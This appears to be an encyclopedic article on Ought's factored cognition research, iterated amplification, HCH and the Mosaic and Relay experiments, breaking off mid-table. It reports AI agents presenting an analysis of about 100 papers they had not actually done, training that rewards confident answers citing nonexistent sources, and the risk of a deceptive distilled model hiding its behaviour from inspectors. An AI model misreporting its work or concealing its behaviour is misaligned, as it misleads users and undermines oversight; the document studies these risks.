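# Ought's factored cognition and the process-based supervision of language-model reasoning

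## The problem Ought set out to solve

Factored cognition means splitting a complex piece of thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, so that whoever does one needs to know little about the rest. Ought, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, made the idea its main project in 2018 and spent two years testing it on people. When language models (AI systems that read and write text) became more capable, the lab used the idea to argue that people should train a model by supervising the steps it takes to reach an answer, instead of rewarding it for the answer alone.

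Machine learning had produced programs that played Go better than any person, because a won game is easy to recognise, but nobody knew how to train a program in the same way to advise on climate policy or career choices. In its October 2019 progress update, Ought wrote that AI so far helped only with tasks that have "clear metrics or fast empirical feedback loops", and described its mission as making AI "just as useful for open-ended questions".

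### The lab and its backers

Andreas Stuhlmüller founded Ought to build tools that help people reason, after a doctorate in cognitive science at MIT and a research post at Stanford. In a 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, he recalled choosing a non-profit lab because a university was a poor place to hire engineers and the technology was too young for a start-up. Ought's first tax return, available through Siviq's *Ought Inc*, starts on 12 September 2017, when it received a first gift of $18,275. Another $100,000 arrived ten days later, and the form gives the donor's name as "Mr. Distinguished Donor".

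According to an early Ought team page, the board also included the researchers Owain Evans, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. Christiano had devised iterated amplification, a training scheme in which a model learns to imitate a person who is helped by copies of that model. In much of its early work, Ought tried to find out whether such a scheme could work.

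Christiano also influenced Ought's funding. The foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $525,000 in May 2018 as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Its reasons, listed in *Ought — General Support (2018)*, included that Christiano, one of its technical advisers, was excited by the plan and that it trusted his judgement. Of the $3.8 million in new donations that Ought (2020) announced, $2,593,333 came from Open Philanthropy and $900,000 from Christiano. He was thus a board member, a large donor, an adviser to the largest donor and the author of the theory under test. The early confidence in Ought therefore came from fewer independent judgements than the list of donors suggests, though this doesn't count against the research. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, the lab had also received $5 million from the Future Fund.

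Jungwon Byun, previously head of growth at the lending company Upstart, joined Ought as chief operating officer in June 2019, and Ought later listed her as a cofounder. She told Latent Space that people were building "the most powerful optimizer of our time" without having worked out what it should optimize, and that with her background in marketing she wanted to do more with it than generate ads. Ought was small when she joined. It spent $546,024 in the year to February 2019 and $1.18 million the following year, according to the filings collected in ProPublica's *Ought Inc*. In August 2022 it still had only ten people, a year before its research assistant, Elicit, became a separate company.

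### Training on a score

A machine-learning model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Training repeats one loop. The model turns an input into an output, the output receives a score, and an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. If θ stands for the parameters, R for the score and η for a small step size, one round of the loop is

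θ ← θ + η · ∂R/∂θ

where ∂R/∂θ measures how the score responds to a small change in each parameter. Sometimes the score comes from a person or from the result of a game, and no formula connects it to the parameters. The algorithm then estimates the direction by trial: it makes outputs that scored well more probable and outputs that scored badly less so. After many rounds the model does whatever tends to score well on examples like those it practised on.

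End-to-end training does not require anyone to know how the task is done. Suppose a system has two stages, one that summarises the evidence and one that turns the summary into a recommendation. A designer could train the first stage on whether its summaries are accurate. In end-to-end training, the designer scores only the recommendation, and the algorithm adjusts both stages to raise that score. If slanted summaries lead to higher-scoring recommendations, the first stage will drift towards writing them, even though the designer's diagram still shows it as a summariser.

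Andreas Stuhlmüller (2018), in a talk he gave to several research groups that spring, acknowledged that this indifference to method is a large part of AI's appeal over ordinary programming. He was concerned about alignment, meaning whether all of a system's work is directed at the task people intend it to help with. Alignment depends on how the system makes decisions, which end-to-end training shapes only indirectly, through their results.

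### When results come late or never

Training a model on results requires many results that arrive quickly. At the EA Global conference in 2019, Stuhlmüller compared pairs of tasks to show where such results are lacking. Anyone can tell whether a company's revenue went up, but whether the company created more value for the world depends on consequences that may take years to appear. Persuading someone to buy a book also has a clear result, unlike finding a book that will help them.

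Some results take years to arrive. Stuhlmüller's example was choosing which charitable causes to support, where outcomes may take ten years or longer and still need interpretation. A Go program can finish an enormous number of games in the decade before a ten-year forecast can be scored. Other results are too risky to collect. One way to learn the risks of deploying an AI system, for instance, is to deploy it and see what goes wrong. And much policy advice can't be fully evaluated even after a long wait, because a government that adopts one climate policy never observes the same country under the policy it rejected.

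A person could read the answer and score it instead, but they may not be able to tell whether it is good. Stuhlmüller gave the example of someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. One expert says the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and another says the surgery will pay for itself over ten years. A layperson can't tell which answer is better. Asking the experts for their reasoning helps only so much, because people consult experts who know more than they do. Stuhlmüller also assumed, as a deliberately harsh starting point, that the experts care only about their score. That assumption fits a machine-learning model fairly well, at least as far as its training goes.

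### Looking good and being good

Suppose a rater scores answers from 0 to 10. A careful answer deserves a 7, but the rater gives it a 6 because it admits doubt. A confident answer that cites a nonexistent source deserves a 3, but the rater has no time to look up the source and gives it an 8. Training on these scores makes answers like the confident one more likely, even if the model has no intention to deceive and the rater isn't careless. Each score is the answer's quality plus the rater's error, and training raises the total through whichever part is easier to increase. For a weak model, that may well be quality. A stronger model can produce more kinds of answers, including more that exploit the rater's error, so people who worry about this problem expect it to get worse as models improve.

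Ought pointed to mild versions already in use in 2020, systems tuned for retweets or video views, which are "signals that look appealing instead of actually being good". People respond to scores in the same way. In his 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller described a funder who pays a university to find the best treatment for cancer. The researchers also care about looking impressive, because that helps them with papers and citations. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, though they mostly study cases where the outcome eventually becomes known, as a firm's profits do.

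Stuhlmüller described a more recent case in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. He and his colleagues had told several AI research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When they then asked how many papers the agents had really analysed, they got replies admitting that the work had not been done. Someone who read only the finished analysis would not have known. Stuhlmüller blamed training that rewards outputs without checking the process. He called the test anecdotal and did not say how many runs it involved, and his company sells an alternative, so the test is weak evidence of how often agents do this.

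### Counting the cells of a frog

*Paedophryne amauensis* is a frog from the rain forests of New Guinea, about the size of a housefly. How many cells are there in an adult? Ought put that question into a set of examples for teaching GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to break questions down. Hardly anyone could answer it from memory, and nobody is going to count. Ought's decomposition, its way of splitting the task and putting the answers back together, has three parts:

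- A1: the volume of an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*
- A2: the volume of a cell in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*
- Aggregation: A1 / A2

Ought's example gives only the formula, so the numbers here are rough. For A1, a helper looks up the frog's length, which *World's Smallest Frog Found* (Dell'Amore, 2012) gives as 7.7 millimetres on average. If the body is roughly an ellipsoid, 3 millimetres wide and 2.5 high (both guesses), its volume is π/6 × 7.7 × 3 × 2.5, or about 30 cubic millimetres. For A2, another helper assumes a round cell 16 micrometres across, which gives π/6 × 16³, or about 2,100 cubic micrometres. A cubic millimetre holds a billion cubic micrometres, so whoever does the division divides 30 billion by 2,100 and gets about 14 million cells.

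The first helper needs a reference work and some school geometry, but no cell biology. The second needs to know how big animal cells are, but not how long this frog is. The person who divides must keep the units straight but need not know where either number came from. No one needs to have counted a frog's cells, know why the question was asked, or hold the whole problem in mind while working on a part. The parts are also easier to check than the whole, because anyone can look up the frog's length of 7.7 millimetres, while a stranger has little way to check the answer of 14 million.

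Somebody did have to see that dividing one volume by the other would answer the question, and that step rests on assumptions that neither helper can notice. The formula treats the frog as if it were made entirely of cells. If a fifth of its volume is fluid, bone mineral and stomach contents, the count is too high by a quarter. The phrase "a cell" causes a worse problem. The division calls for the average volume over all the frog's cells, including large numbers of small blood cells, but a helper who sees only A2 might reasonably pick a typical muscle cell. That helper has no way of knowing how much the choice of diameter affects the answer. Volume goes with the cube of the diameter, so using 8 micrometres instead of 16 raises the answer from 14 million to about 113 million.

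### Two bets

Ought's first bet was that hard thinking can be divided in this way. In 2018, Stuhlmüller asked, "How decomposable is cognitive work?" In a later summary of its experiments, Ought asked under what conditions a group can accomplish a complex task when each member has only minimal context. The frog example is easy to divide because one line of arithmetic joins its parts. The eye surgery example is harder. A helper can list the factors that ten online posts mention, and anyone who reads the posts can check the list. But deciding between surgery and glasses based on those factors takes judgement, and Ought's bet was that this judgement can also be broken into pieces small enough for someone to check.

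The second bet was that supervising the parts is safer than supervising the result. Ought's introduction to the subject, *Factored Cognition*, calls a system process-based if it consists of steps that people understand and supervise directly, and outcome-based if end-to-end training has optimised it for its final results. Stuhlmüller had argued in 2018 that in a system made of steps people endorse, any bad outcome has to come about through a series of those steps. He called this "far from a guarantee", but thought it a much better starting point than a system whose workings nobody chose.

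Ought treats the first bet as a condition of the second, since reasoning has to be split into explicit pieces before anyone can supervise them. But supervising steps might work even if thinking divides badly among helpers who see little of the context, because a single model can write out a long argument with all of the context in view and a supervisor can still check it line by line. A task might also divide cleanly and still go better when somebody scores only the final answer. The frog example illustrates the risk in the second bet. A supervisor could approve the geometry, the cell diameter and the division one by one, because each looks sensible, and still accept a total that is wrong by a factor of eight.

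## 2016 to 2018: answering a hard question through a tree of easier ones

The frog question needed one split and two helpers. A harder question needs helpers who split their own parts again, and in January 2016 Paul Christiano described a version in which this splitting can continue without limit. In his description, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

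Christiano wanted HCH to be a precise stand-in for a person's considered judgement, the view they would reach after thinking a matter through properly. Nobody can build HCH, and he did not propose to. He thought it had plenty of problems but knew of nothing better.

### Counting the people

The circular definition is easier to handle from the bottom up. Write H(q, A) for the answer that a person gives to question q when they may put subquestions to an answering system A. Then

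HCH₀(q) = H(q, nobody)

HCHₙ(q) = H(q, HCHₙ₋₁)

At depth 0, a person answers alone. At depth 1, they have helpers who work alone, at depth 2 their helpers have helpers, and so on. HCH is the limit of the answers as the depth grows, if they converge. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes it as a fixed point, meaning that adding one more person at the top of the tree changes nothing because the tree already includes that person.

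Only the finite versions could ever run, and they grow quickly. If everyone asks b subquestions and there are d levels below the top, the number of people is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1)

If each person asks ten subquestions and the tree has six levels of subquestions, answering one question takes 1,111,111 people. Ought had in mind about 15 minutes of work per person, which adds up to about 278,000 hours, or 139 years of full-time work for one person. With as many people as possible working in parallel, the answer might be ready within two hours, but few questions would justify hiring a million people.

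### Replacing the tree with a model

Iterated amplification is Christiano's way of getting the tree's answers without the tree. It repeats two operations. In amplification, a person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model. In distillation, a new model learns to give the same answers directly, without the person or the copies. If M stands for the model,

M₀ = Distill(H)

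Mₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Mₙ))

If distillation were perfect, M₀ would answer like a person working alone, M₁ like a person with helpers like that (HCH₁), and M₆ like the tree of 1,111,111 people. Yet no step would need a group larger than one person and ten copies of a model. If each model needed 20,000 example answers (an invented figure), training all seven would take 140,000 sessions of human work, about an eighth of what the tree needs for a single question. M₆ could then keep answering questions indefinitely.

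AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had already used a similar loop. It searched through many possible continuations to find a better move than its neural network would have guessed, then trained the network to guess that move without searching. The improved network made the next search better. The rules of Go determine who has won, whereas the only standard in iterated amplification is the person's way of splitting questions and combining the answers.

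The loop works only if a person with copies of the model does better than one copy, and keeps doing better as the model improves. The advantage in any one round can be small. Christiano hoped that general ability has a threshold, above which someone who can delegate to equally able assistants can eventually solve anything a more intelligent system could. Hubinger pointed out that this could fail if some problems need a flash of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, in which case no number of rounds would help. Critics of HCH later argued this much more forcefully.

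The scheme is safe only if amplification doesn't combine aligned parts into a system that pursues a goal none of them had, and distillation doesn't produce a model that copies the right answers in training but behaves differently elsewhere. To catch such a model, Hubinger considered having the person inspect each new model with help from an earlier one, but he warned that a deceptive model might hide what it was doing even from a stronger inspector. Because each model helps train the next, an undetected fault in one round can spread to all later rounds.

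The two aims also conflict. A cautious person who refuses to act on anything they can't follow makes the system safer but less capable. Christiano said in 2016 that he did not know whether a prudent person could achieve both. Ought took on the part of the problem that concerned people, which was whether amplification could keep adding ability without adding bad goals.

### Five puzzles with known answers

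The first test of the loop, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), used five small computer science puzzles and a program that did the splitting in place of a person. The table gives the puzzles at their full size, and its last column shows how many times the training process consulted the program.

| Puzzle | Question | How the program splits it | Consultations |
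|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k rounds of the same shuffle of 64 items? | Ask where it is after half the rounds, then ask again from there | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Look up the definition, ask for the two values in it, look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
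| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | Ask for the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, add 1 | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all strings that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

In the shuffle task, a question might be where an item lands after 13 rounds. The program has the model predict where the item lands after 6 rounds, then where an item starting from that place lands after another 6, and looks up the effect of the last round. Single-round lookups are always available and correct, but any smaller question that covers more than one round goes to the model. The model starts by guessing at random, so early answers about 13 rounds are worthless. The program can answer questions about two or three rounds with lookups alone, and the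 model learns from those answers. Once the model can predict 3 rounds, the program can use its predictions to answer questions about 6. After the model learns to predict 6 rounds, the program can answer questions about 13.

Because real people would be expensive in the program's role, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the program. Four processes ran side by side. The program answered some questions with the first model's help, and the researchers recorded each of its decisions. The second model learned from these records which subquestion to ask next and how to combine the answers. It also took the program's place to answer many more questions, and the first model learned from those answers. The second model had to keep learning because the first model's answers kept changing.

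On all five puzzles, the model did about as well as one trained on the correct answers. At worst it learned modestly more slowly, and it needed about twice the computation per question. The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while the program made between 6,000 and 24,000 contributions. Learning to halve a number of shuffles is much easier than learning to predict where the item lands after 63 of them.

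This was evidence that the loop can be stable. A model that learns from its own earlier answers could easily have amplified its errors, and the training never corrected it against the true solutions. Errors did build up from one level to the next, but only slightly. In the shortest-path puzzle, even a clumsy split worked, because each round only had to improve the answers a little. To find the first point on the way, the program asks the model for that point and usually gets a poor suggestion at first. It then compares this with another suggestion or a random neighbour and keeps whichever seems closer to the goal.

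But the researchers already knew a correct way to split each puzzle into subquestions. They wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The puzzles also had known solutions, so the researchers could check whether training had worked, which nobody could do for the kind of question the method is meant for. And they could choose practice questions that covered every subquestion the program would ask. For a realistic task, such as their example of giving advice on a transit system, a designer would have to guess what subquestions people might think of.

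OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short account for a wider audience, gives a more realistic example. Someone defending a computer network could split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The first two parts seem suited to separate helpers. The last is harder to give to a helper who knows little about the rest, because it requires understanding both servers and routers.

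The trained model also didn't retain the reasoning that had produced its training answers. It learned to give the final answer directly, by whatever method worked, and Christiano and colleagues expected that method to generally differ from the way questions were split up in training. They considered this an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. But it is a difficulty for Ought's second bet, since people can check every step of the amplified system and still end up using a distilled model whose steps they can't see.

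Language models later made the same loop easy to try on written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, a model solves addition problems by writing out its reasoning, and its successor learns to give the same answers without the reasoning. The successor can then solve longer problems by writing out its own reasoning, and the loop repeats.

### Workspaces and closed boxes

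Andreas Stuhlmüller's 2018 talk, "Factored Cognition", covered the half of the scheme that the experiments had left out. He contrasted external supervision, in which people reward a system for what it produces, with internal supervision, in which they also supervise how it thinks. He compared external supervision to evolution, which selects for success and leaves the methods to chance. Under internal supervision, a system would learn from records of people thinking, and those records would have to include all the important parts of their thinking.

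Ought's solution was the workspace, a page with one question on it. The person who gets the page can write notes, ask subquestions or answer the question. Each subquestion goes on a new page to someone else, who sees only that subquestion from the first page. A budget limits how much work a person can delegate from each page. If nobody spends more than about 15 minutes on a page, no one can develop a private understanding of the whole problem, and the group has to write down whatever it knows.

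Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* works through the multiplication 351 × 5019. The person at the top asks one helper for 300 × 5019 and receives 1,505,700, then asks another for 50 × 5019 and receives 250,950. The person then asks a third helper to add those two numbers and 5,019, and replies with the sum, 1,761,669. None of the helpers needs to know that the original number was 351.

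This works for numbers but fails for a question about a novel, because the next person can't read a whole novel pasted into the question in a quarter of an hour. Stuhlmüller's solution was the pointer, a label that stands for some content and hides it until someone chooses to open it. A person can pass the label "#1" to a helper without having seen the text behind it. A book becomes a chain of pointers, each of which opens to a sentence and a pointer to the rest.

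Pointers also let a computer reuse human work. Suppose someone has to find the length of a list hidden behind #1. They ask whether #1 is empty. If it is, they answer 0. Otherwise, they ask for the list without its first item, ask for the length of that shorter list, and add 1. They never look at the items, so the page would look the same to them for any other list, and the computer can store what they did and repeat it. A list of a thousand names leads to 1,001 pages about length, but people need to handle only two of them, one for an empty list and one for a non-empty list. The computer also has to answer the small questions about emptiness and addition, which people can teach it to answer in the same way.

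Storing actions like this is called caching, and Stuhlmüller acknowledged its limits. A computer could also predict what a person would do on a page that nobody had seen before, but even if it handled 90% of the pages in the tree of 1,111,111, people would still have to do more than 111,000. To make the work feasible, a model has to replace whole branches at once, which requires distillation. Ought also had early evidence that predicting people is difficult. In a side project with researchers at Oxford, it tried to predict the judgements people reach after thinking for longer about political claims and rough numerical estimates. Ought reported in July 2018 that the project had taken about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time for "relatively little scientific gain", and attributed much of the difficulty to the data.

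Stuhlmüller left open whether every kind of thinking would fit on these pages. His example of a hard case was a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has picked up concepts and instincts from weeks of solving easier problems. People with 15 minutes each would need to write all of that down, and he said it wasn't clear to him how they could. He likened the project to the symbolic AI of earlier decades, which had tried and failed to write intelligence out as explicit rules. He thought Ought's main advantage was that it could use absurdly long computations, because a trained model would eventually replace them.

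He later listed what he would change about the talk. He would have presented factored cognition as an open research question, and said more clearly that a positive answer would not by itself make any AI system safe. He would also have described distillation as training on rewards instead of imitation, since a competitive system would probably need rewards. This is a large concession, because imitation limits a model to things a person might do, while a model trained on rewards can learn to exploit the person who gives them.

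He also thought that "internal supervision" conflated three ideas. The first is a model that takes visible steps, each of which an expert would approve. The second is a model that only reproduces the final answers of a large tree of experts. The third is looking inside such a model to check that it does what the tree would have done. Only the first gives people the step-by-step oversight that the whole scheme had seemed to offer in the talk.

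He admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in his examples. Splitting a rough estimate into two numbers is easy because people already know how to do it. To go far beyond what people know, the process would have to find general methods for learning new concepts and reasoning with them, and he expected those to be harder to get right.

### Two lambda terms

Ought built software to try these ideas out. Ben Weinstein-Raun wrote Patchwork, a command-line program that shows a person one page at a time. Ought's public description, *Patchwork*, lists four commands the person can use: ask a subquestion, rewrite the notes, unlock a pointer, or reply. The program assumes that the same page always leads to the same action, so it never shows the same page twice and instead reuses the first action recorded for it, although people are less consistent than that.

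Patchwork has no budgets, so a stored action could in principle trigger itself forever, and the programmers had to add a check for loops. Budgets would have prevented the loops but made caching less effective, because a page with a budget of 990 looks different from the same page with a budget of 1,000. One suggested fix was to show people the budget only to the nearest power of ten. Another problem arises because someone can pass on the answer to a subquestion before it exists. If the helper then gives up, the next person may be asked "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?"

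Derek Elkins, whom Ought hired in November 2018, wrote a successor called Affable in Haskell. Affable can turn its stored human actions into a readable Haskell program. In effect, people write a program by answering questions, which they need to do only when the computer reaches a situation it has no instruction for.

Elkins used it for a striking demonstration. The lambda calculus is a tiny formal language in which everything is a function, and in which one can nevertheless express any computation. The term λx.x, for example, stands for the function that returns whatever it receives. Elkins asked Affable what two terms evaluate to:

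(λx.x)(λy.y)

(λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z)

The first term applies the identity function, which returns its input, to another copy of itself, so the result is λy.y. The second starts with a function that takes two inputs and returns the first, so the result is λw.w. Elkins split the evaluation into small questions that followed a standard procedure, the CEK machine, which keeps track of the expression under evaluation, the values of the variables so far, and the work still to be done. Ought reported that once he had answered the questions for these two terms, Affable could evaluate every later term without human help, including terms that calculate powers of numbers and terms that run forever.

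Two examples can be enough because the language has so few parts. An expression is a variable, a function, or one expression applied to another, and the procedure has a fixed rule for each case. In the first term, Elkins had to look up the variable most recently given a value. In the second, he had to look past the most recent one to an earlier one. Everything else about a term can stay behind pointers, so a huge expression produces the same few pages as a small one but repeats them many more times.

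This shows that, in principle, a group of people who each see one small page can carry out any computation, given enough pages. If factored cognition fails on some problem, the reason can't be that the pages are unable to express the solution. But this is very little evidence about whether a group would find the solution, because Elkins knew the procedure before he started and his answers passed it on to the machine piece by piece. Stuhlmüller had made the same distinction in his talk, where he said the difficulty is for people to come up with the right program when each of them does only a short task.

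Lambda terms also suit caching unusually well, because their meaning depends entirely on their form. Someone judging whether an argument for eye surgery is convincing must open the pointer and read the argument. The page then contains that argument's wording, so the stored judgement applies only to that wording, and even a question that means the same thing in different words would need a new answer. Affable's success therefore doesn't suggest that two examples, or even two million, would automate the evaluation of arguments. Ought turned to human volunteers to see how far people could get with real questions, using two web apps called Mosaic and Relay.

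### Ninety-nine per cent right

Large trees are also vulnerable to ordinary mistakes. Ought pointed out that if someone in the middle of the tree gives a wrong answer, and the people who use it aren't careful, the final answer may be wrong too. The more people take part, the more likely it is that at least one of them will make a mistake.

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step is right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes on different steps are independent, the chance that all 100 succeed is

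0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so nearly two attempts in three fail. The usual remedy is to have three people do each step separately and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong, assuming the worst case in which wrong answers agree. That happens with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

and the chance that all 100 steps succeed rises to 0.999702¹⁰⁰, or about 97%, for three times the work.

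In the tree of 1,111,111 people, a 1% error rate means about 11,000 mistakes. Taking the majority of three answers at each step would leave about 330. Taking a majority of three such majorities, which needs nine answers per step, would reduce the expected number to 0.3 and leave the whole tree free of mistakes about 74% of the time. With voting, unreliable helpers hardly seem to matter on these assumptions, but two of the assumptions are questionable.

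One assumption is that counting votes is free of error. Evans and Schulman (2003) give the formula for a component that takes a majority but sometimes reports the wrong result. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier studied this problem for computers built from unreliable parts. If the component fails a sixth of the time or more, voting can't help, and it can stop helping at much lower failure rates. If each of three answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, and so does the count, the result is wrong 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than a single answer. Counting is trivial when three people reply with the same number, but if they write three different paragraphs about eye surgery, someone has to decide which of them agree, and may well get that wrong more than 1% of the time.

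Christiano had run into this in 2016 when he proposed his own voting scheme. In it, three copies of an agent discuss a decision, each suggest an action, and then vote for every suggestion they approve of. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks among them at random. If the copies can't recognise one another's good answers, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. For the scheme to work, the copies must be at least somewhat better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad.

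The other assumption, independence, matters even more. Suppose each person's error rate stays at about 1%, but half of the errors come from steps that mislead all three people at once. Voting can't correct those errors, and the chance of getting through all 100 steps falls from 97% to about 60%. On a question so misleading that each person gets it wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, so voting makes things worse. The frog question could mislead people in this way. Three helpers who each see only "the volume of a cell" may all choose a typical muscle cell, and their agreement would make the mistake look more trustworthy.

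*Universality and security amplification* applies the same distinction to more serious failures. If a helper turns destructive by chance on one day in a million, a group of such helpers can be far safer than any single one, since two are unlikely to turn destructive on the same day. A group doesn't give this protection against a situation that reliably makes a helper turn destructive, because every copy that met it would be affected. Iterated amplification fills nearly every place in its tree with copies of one model, which have the same training and blind spots, so their mistakes are less likely to be independent than those of a group of different people.

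## 2018 to 2019: people solving problems in short, separate turns

By the summer of 2018, two contractors, Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber, had a working first version of Mosaic, a web app for building trees of questions and answers. People had only tried it alone, which didn't test the hard part, because someone who splits a question and then answers the pieces still remembers the original question. In July, Ought (2018) admitted that it should already have run tests with several people, and it planned one in which a manager would hand out pages to about five volunteers. It wanted evidence that took little effort to gather about how much harder a problem becomes when helpers can't see what the others are doing.

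Assigning pages was harder than Ought had expected, so the web developer Zak Miller automated it. His scheduler kept two people from working on the same page, divided the work evenly among the main questions, and assigned subquestions before the questions that depended on them. By December, Ought (2018) had run about 100 participant-hours of experiments, half of them on Mosaic and half on Relay, a simpler app in which people took turns on one shared workspace.

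### Reading in ninety seconds

Ought ran seven one-hour Mosaic sessions online, about one a week. Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies risks from AI) and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. The sessions totalled about 50 participant-hours, including time spent discussing strategy.

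In most sessions a participant had 90 seconds per page, a tenth of the 15 minutes that Stuhlmüller had suggested in his talk. An average reader reads perhaps 350 words in that time, and SAT passages were then 500 to 750 words long. Participants could not read a whole passage in one turn, so they had to divide up the reading as well as the thinking.

Suppose a question asks why the narrator of a story turns down an invitation. The person at the top could ask one helper which paragraphs mention the invitation, ask another what reason those paragraphs give, and compare the reply with the four possible answers. This works if the narrator states the reason. But if the story only hints at it through a quarrel described much earlier, the first helper wouldn't know to report the quarrel, so the second would never see it.

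The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. According to Ought, questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours with factored cognition, roughly 6 to 24 times as long. Those figures must be partly estimates, since each session stopped after an hour. If they refer to elapsed time, with several people working at once, the total working time was even longer.

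More volunteers would not necessarily have made the work faster. Suppose everyone except the helpers at the bottom asks three subquestions, and words each one only after seeing the answer to the last. Only one person can then work at a time. Each person who asks subquestions needs four turns, three to ask and one to reply, and each helper at the bottom needs one. With two levels of subquestions, the whole tree takes 25 turns, or about 38 minutes at 90 seconds each. A third level brings it to 79 turns and nearly two hours. A group can save time by asking subquestions in parallel, but then nobody can use one answer to decide what to ask next.

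### Fewer characters and better-informed helpers

Time limits kept people from learning much about the whole problem, but they also made them frantic. Ought decided it would be better to limit the text passing through each page, for example to 400 characters in and out. A participant could then think for longer about the little they could see. With that limit, it would take ten people to read all of a 4,000-character passage once.

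Stuhlmüller had already suggested that short messages would also remove some security weaknesses and make the work easier to automate, though experiments would have to show how short they could be. Removing the time limit weakens his original scheme a little, since someone who spends half an hour on a page can do a lot of thinking that they never write down.

To save time, Ought also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and no limit on their work. Oracles answered subquestions that a group could obviously have split up further, and the other participants worked on those where this was less certain. For instance, if a branch only required finding every mention of a name, an oracle could supply the list at once.

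This was a sensible use of an hour, but it made any success harder to interpret. Somebody had to decide which branches a group could obviously handle, even though the experiment was testing how well groups handle branches. An oracle who knows the whole passage may also give a more useful answer than an isolated helper would, because the oracle can tell what the question is for.

The groups also needed shared habits. Participants disagreed, for example, about whether to spend all of a page's time budget or return what they couldn't use well. They collected proposed norms in a strategy document, but by December they were not yet following them consistently. Ought at first asked participants to restrain themselves, for example by not opening too many pointers, but later let them do anything Mosaic allowed. It also concluded that it wanted a mostly stable group that could get better at splitting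 questions.

Stuhlmüller was reluctant to draw conclusions about factored cognition from this. He wrote in the December update that, if pressed, he would call it "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". He was confident that the participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. But they had needed practice on this kind of question to get as far as they did, and he suspected that the sessions hadn't reached the real difficulty.

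That reading seems fair, perhaps generous. A group that practises on SAT questions may learn a method for the SAT, which is little evidence of how it would split up a new kind of question. The participants also can't have been very isolated. Someone working without a break at 90 seconds per page would see 40 pages in an hour. One session had five main questions, so that person would see about eight pages from each tree, enough to guess what some of the other pages were about.

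Keeping each person's work isolated from the rest of the tree requires many participants. A reader of Ought's update estimated that a website would need between 600 and 36,000 users to finish a tree within three hours at any time of day. The range is wide partly because he had to guess how much of a tree one person can work on before picking up clues about the rest, which he put at between 10% and 70%.

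### Ten minutes, then a stranger

In 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller included a type of programming puzzle in his list of challenges for factored cognition. People solve these puzzles only after they give up, go to bed, and suddenly realize the answer in the shower the next day. The question was whether a group could solve one if nobody spent more than 15 minutes on it.

Ben Goldhaber built Relay to explore something close to this. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, who had worked with Christiano on the five computer science puzzles. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require an insight and a working program. The first player received a problem, a document for notes, and a code editor. Every ten minutes, a new player took over the notes and code, until someone computed an answer that Project Euler accepted.

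One of the simpler problems on the site asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. For 5 there are six ways, from 4 + 1 down to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. For 100 there are 190,569,291, so listing them by hand is hopeless. But let W(n, k) stand for the number of ways to write n using no number larger than k. Each of these ways either leaves out k or uses it at least once, which gives

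W(n, k) = W(n, k − 1) + W(n − k, k)

A player who finds this rule in ten minutes can leave the next player the clear task of programming it, which takes only a few lines and doesn't require understanding why the rule works. A player who has almost found the rule when time runs out has much less to pass on.

Shlegeris had expected the difficulty to depend heavily on the length of the turns. Ten-second turns seemed impossible to him, and two-week turns quite easy. He also doubted that he could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French in ten-minute turns without translation software, however many copies of himself took part. But he thought building the visible part of an app, where the next task is often obvious, might take less than twice as long as usual.

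### Four problems out of forty

Ought published figures for Relay in December 2018. Goldhaber and Owain Evans later gave slightly different figures in a fuller account, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. LessWrong's index of posts about the lab, *Ought*, lists it under 17 July 2020.

| | December 2018 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98 signed up | 103 volunteered |
| Problems started | 40 | 40 |
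| Attempts | 281 | no figure |
| Total time | about 47 hours | 48 hours |
| Problems with longer relays | 25 with at least five attempts | 25 with more than five people |
| Problems solved | 4 | 4 |

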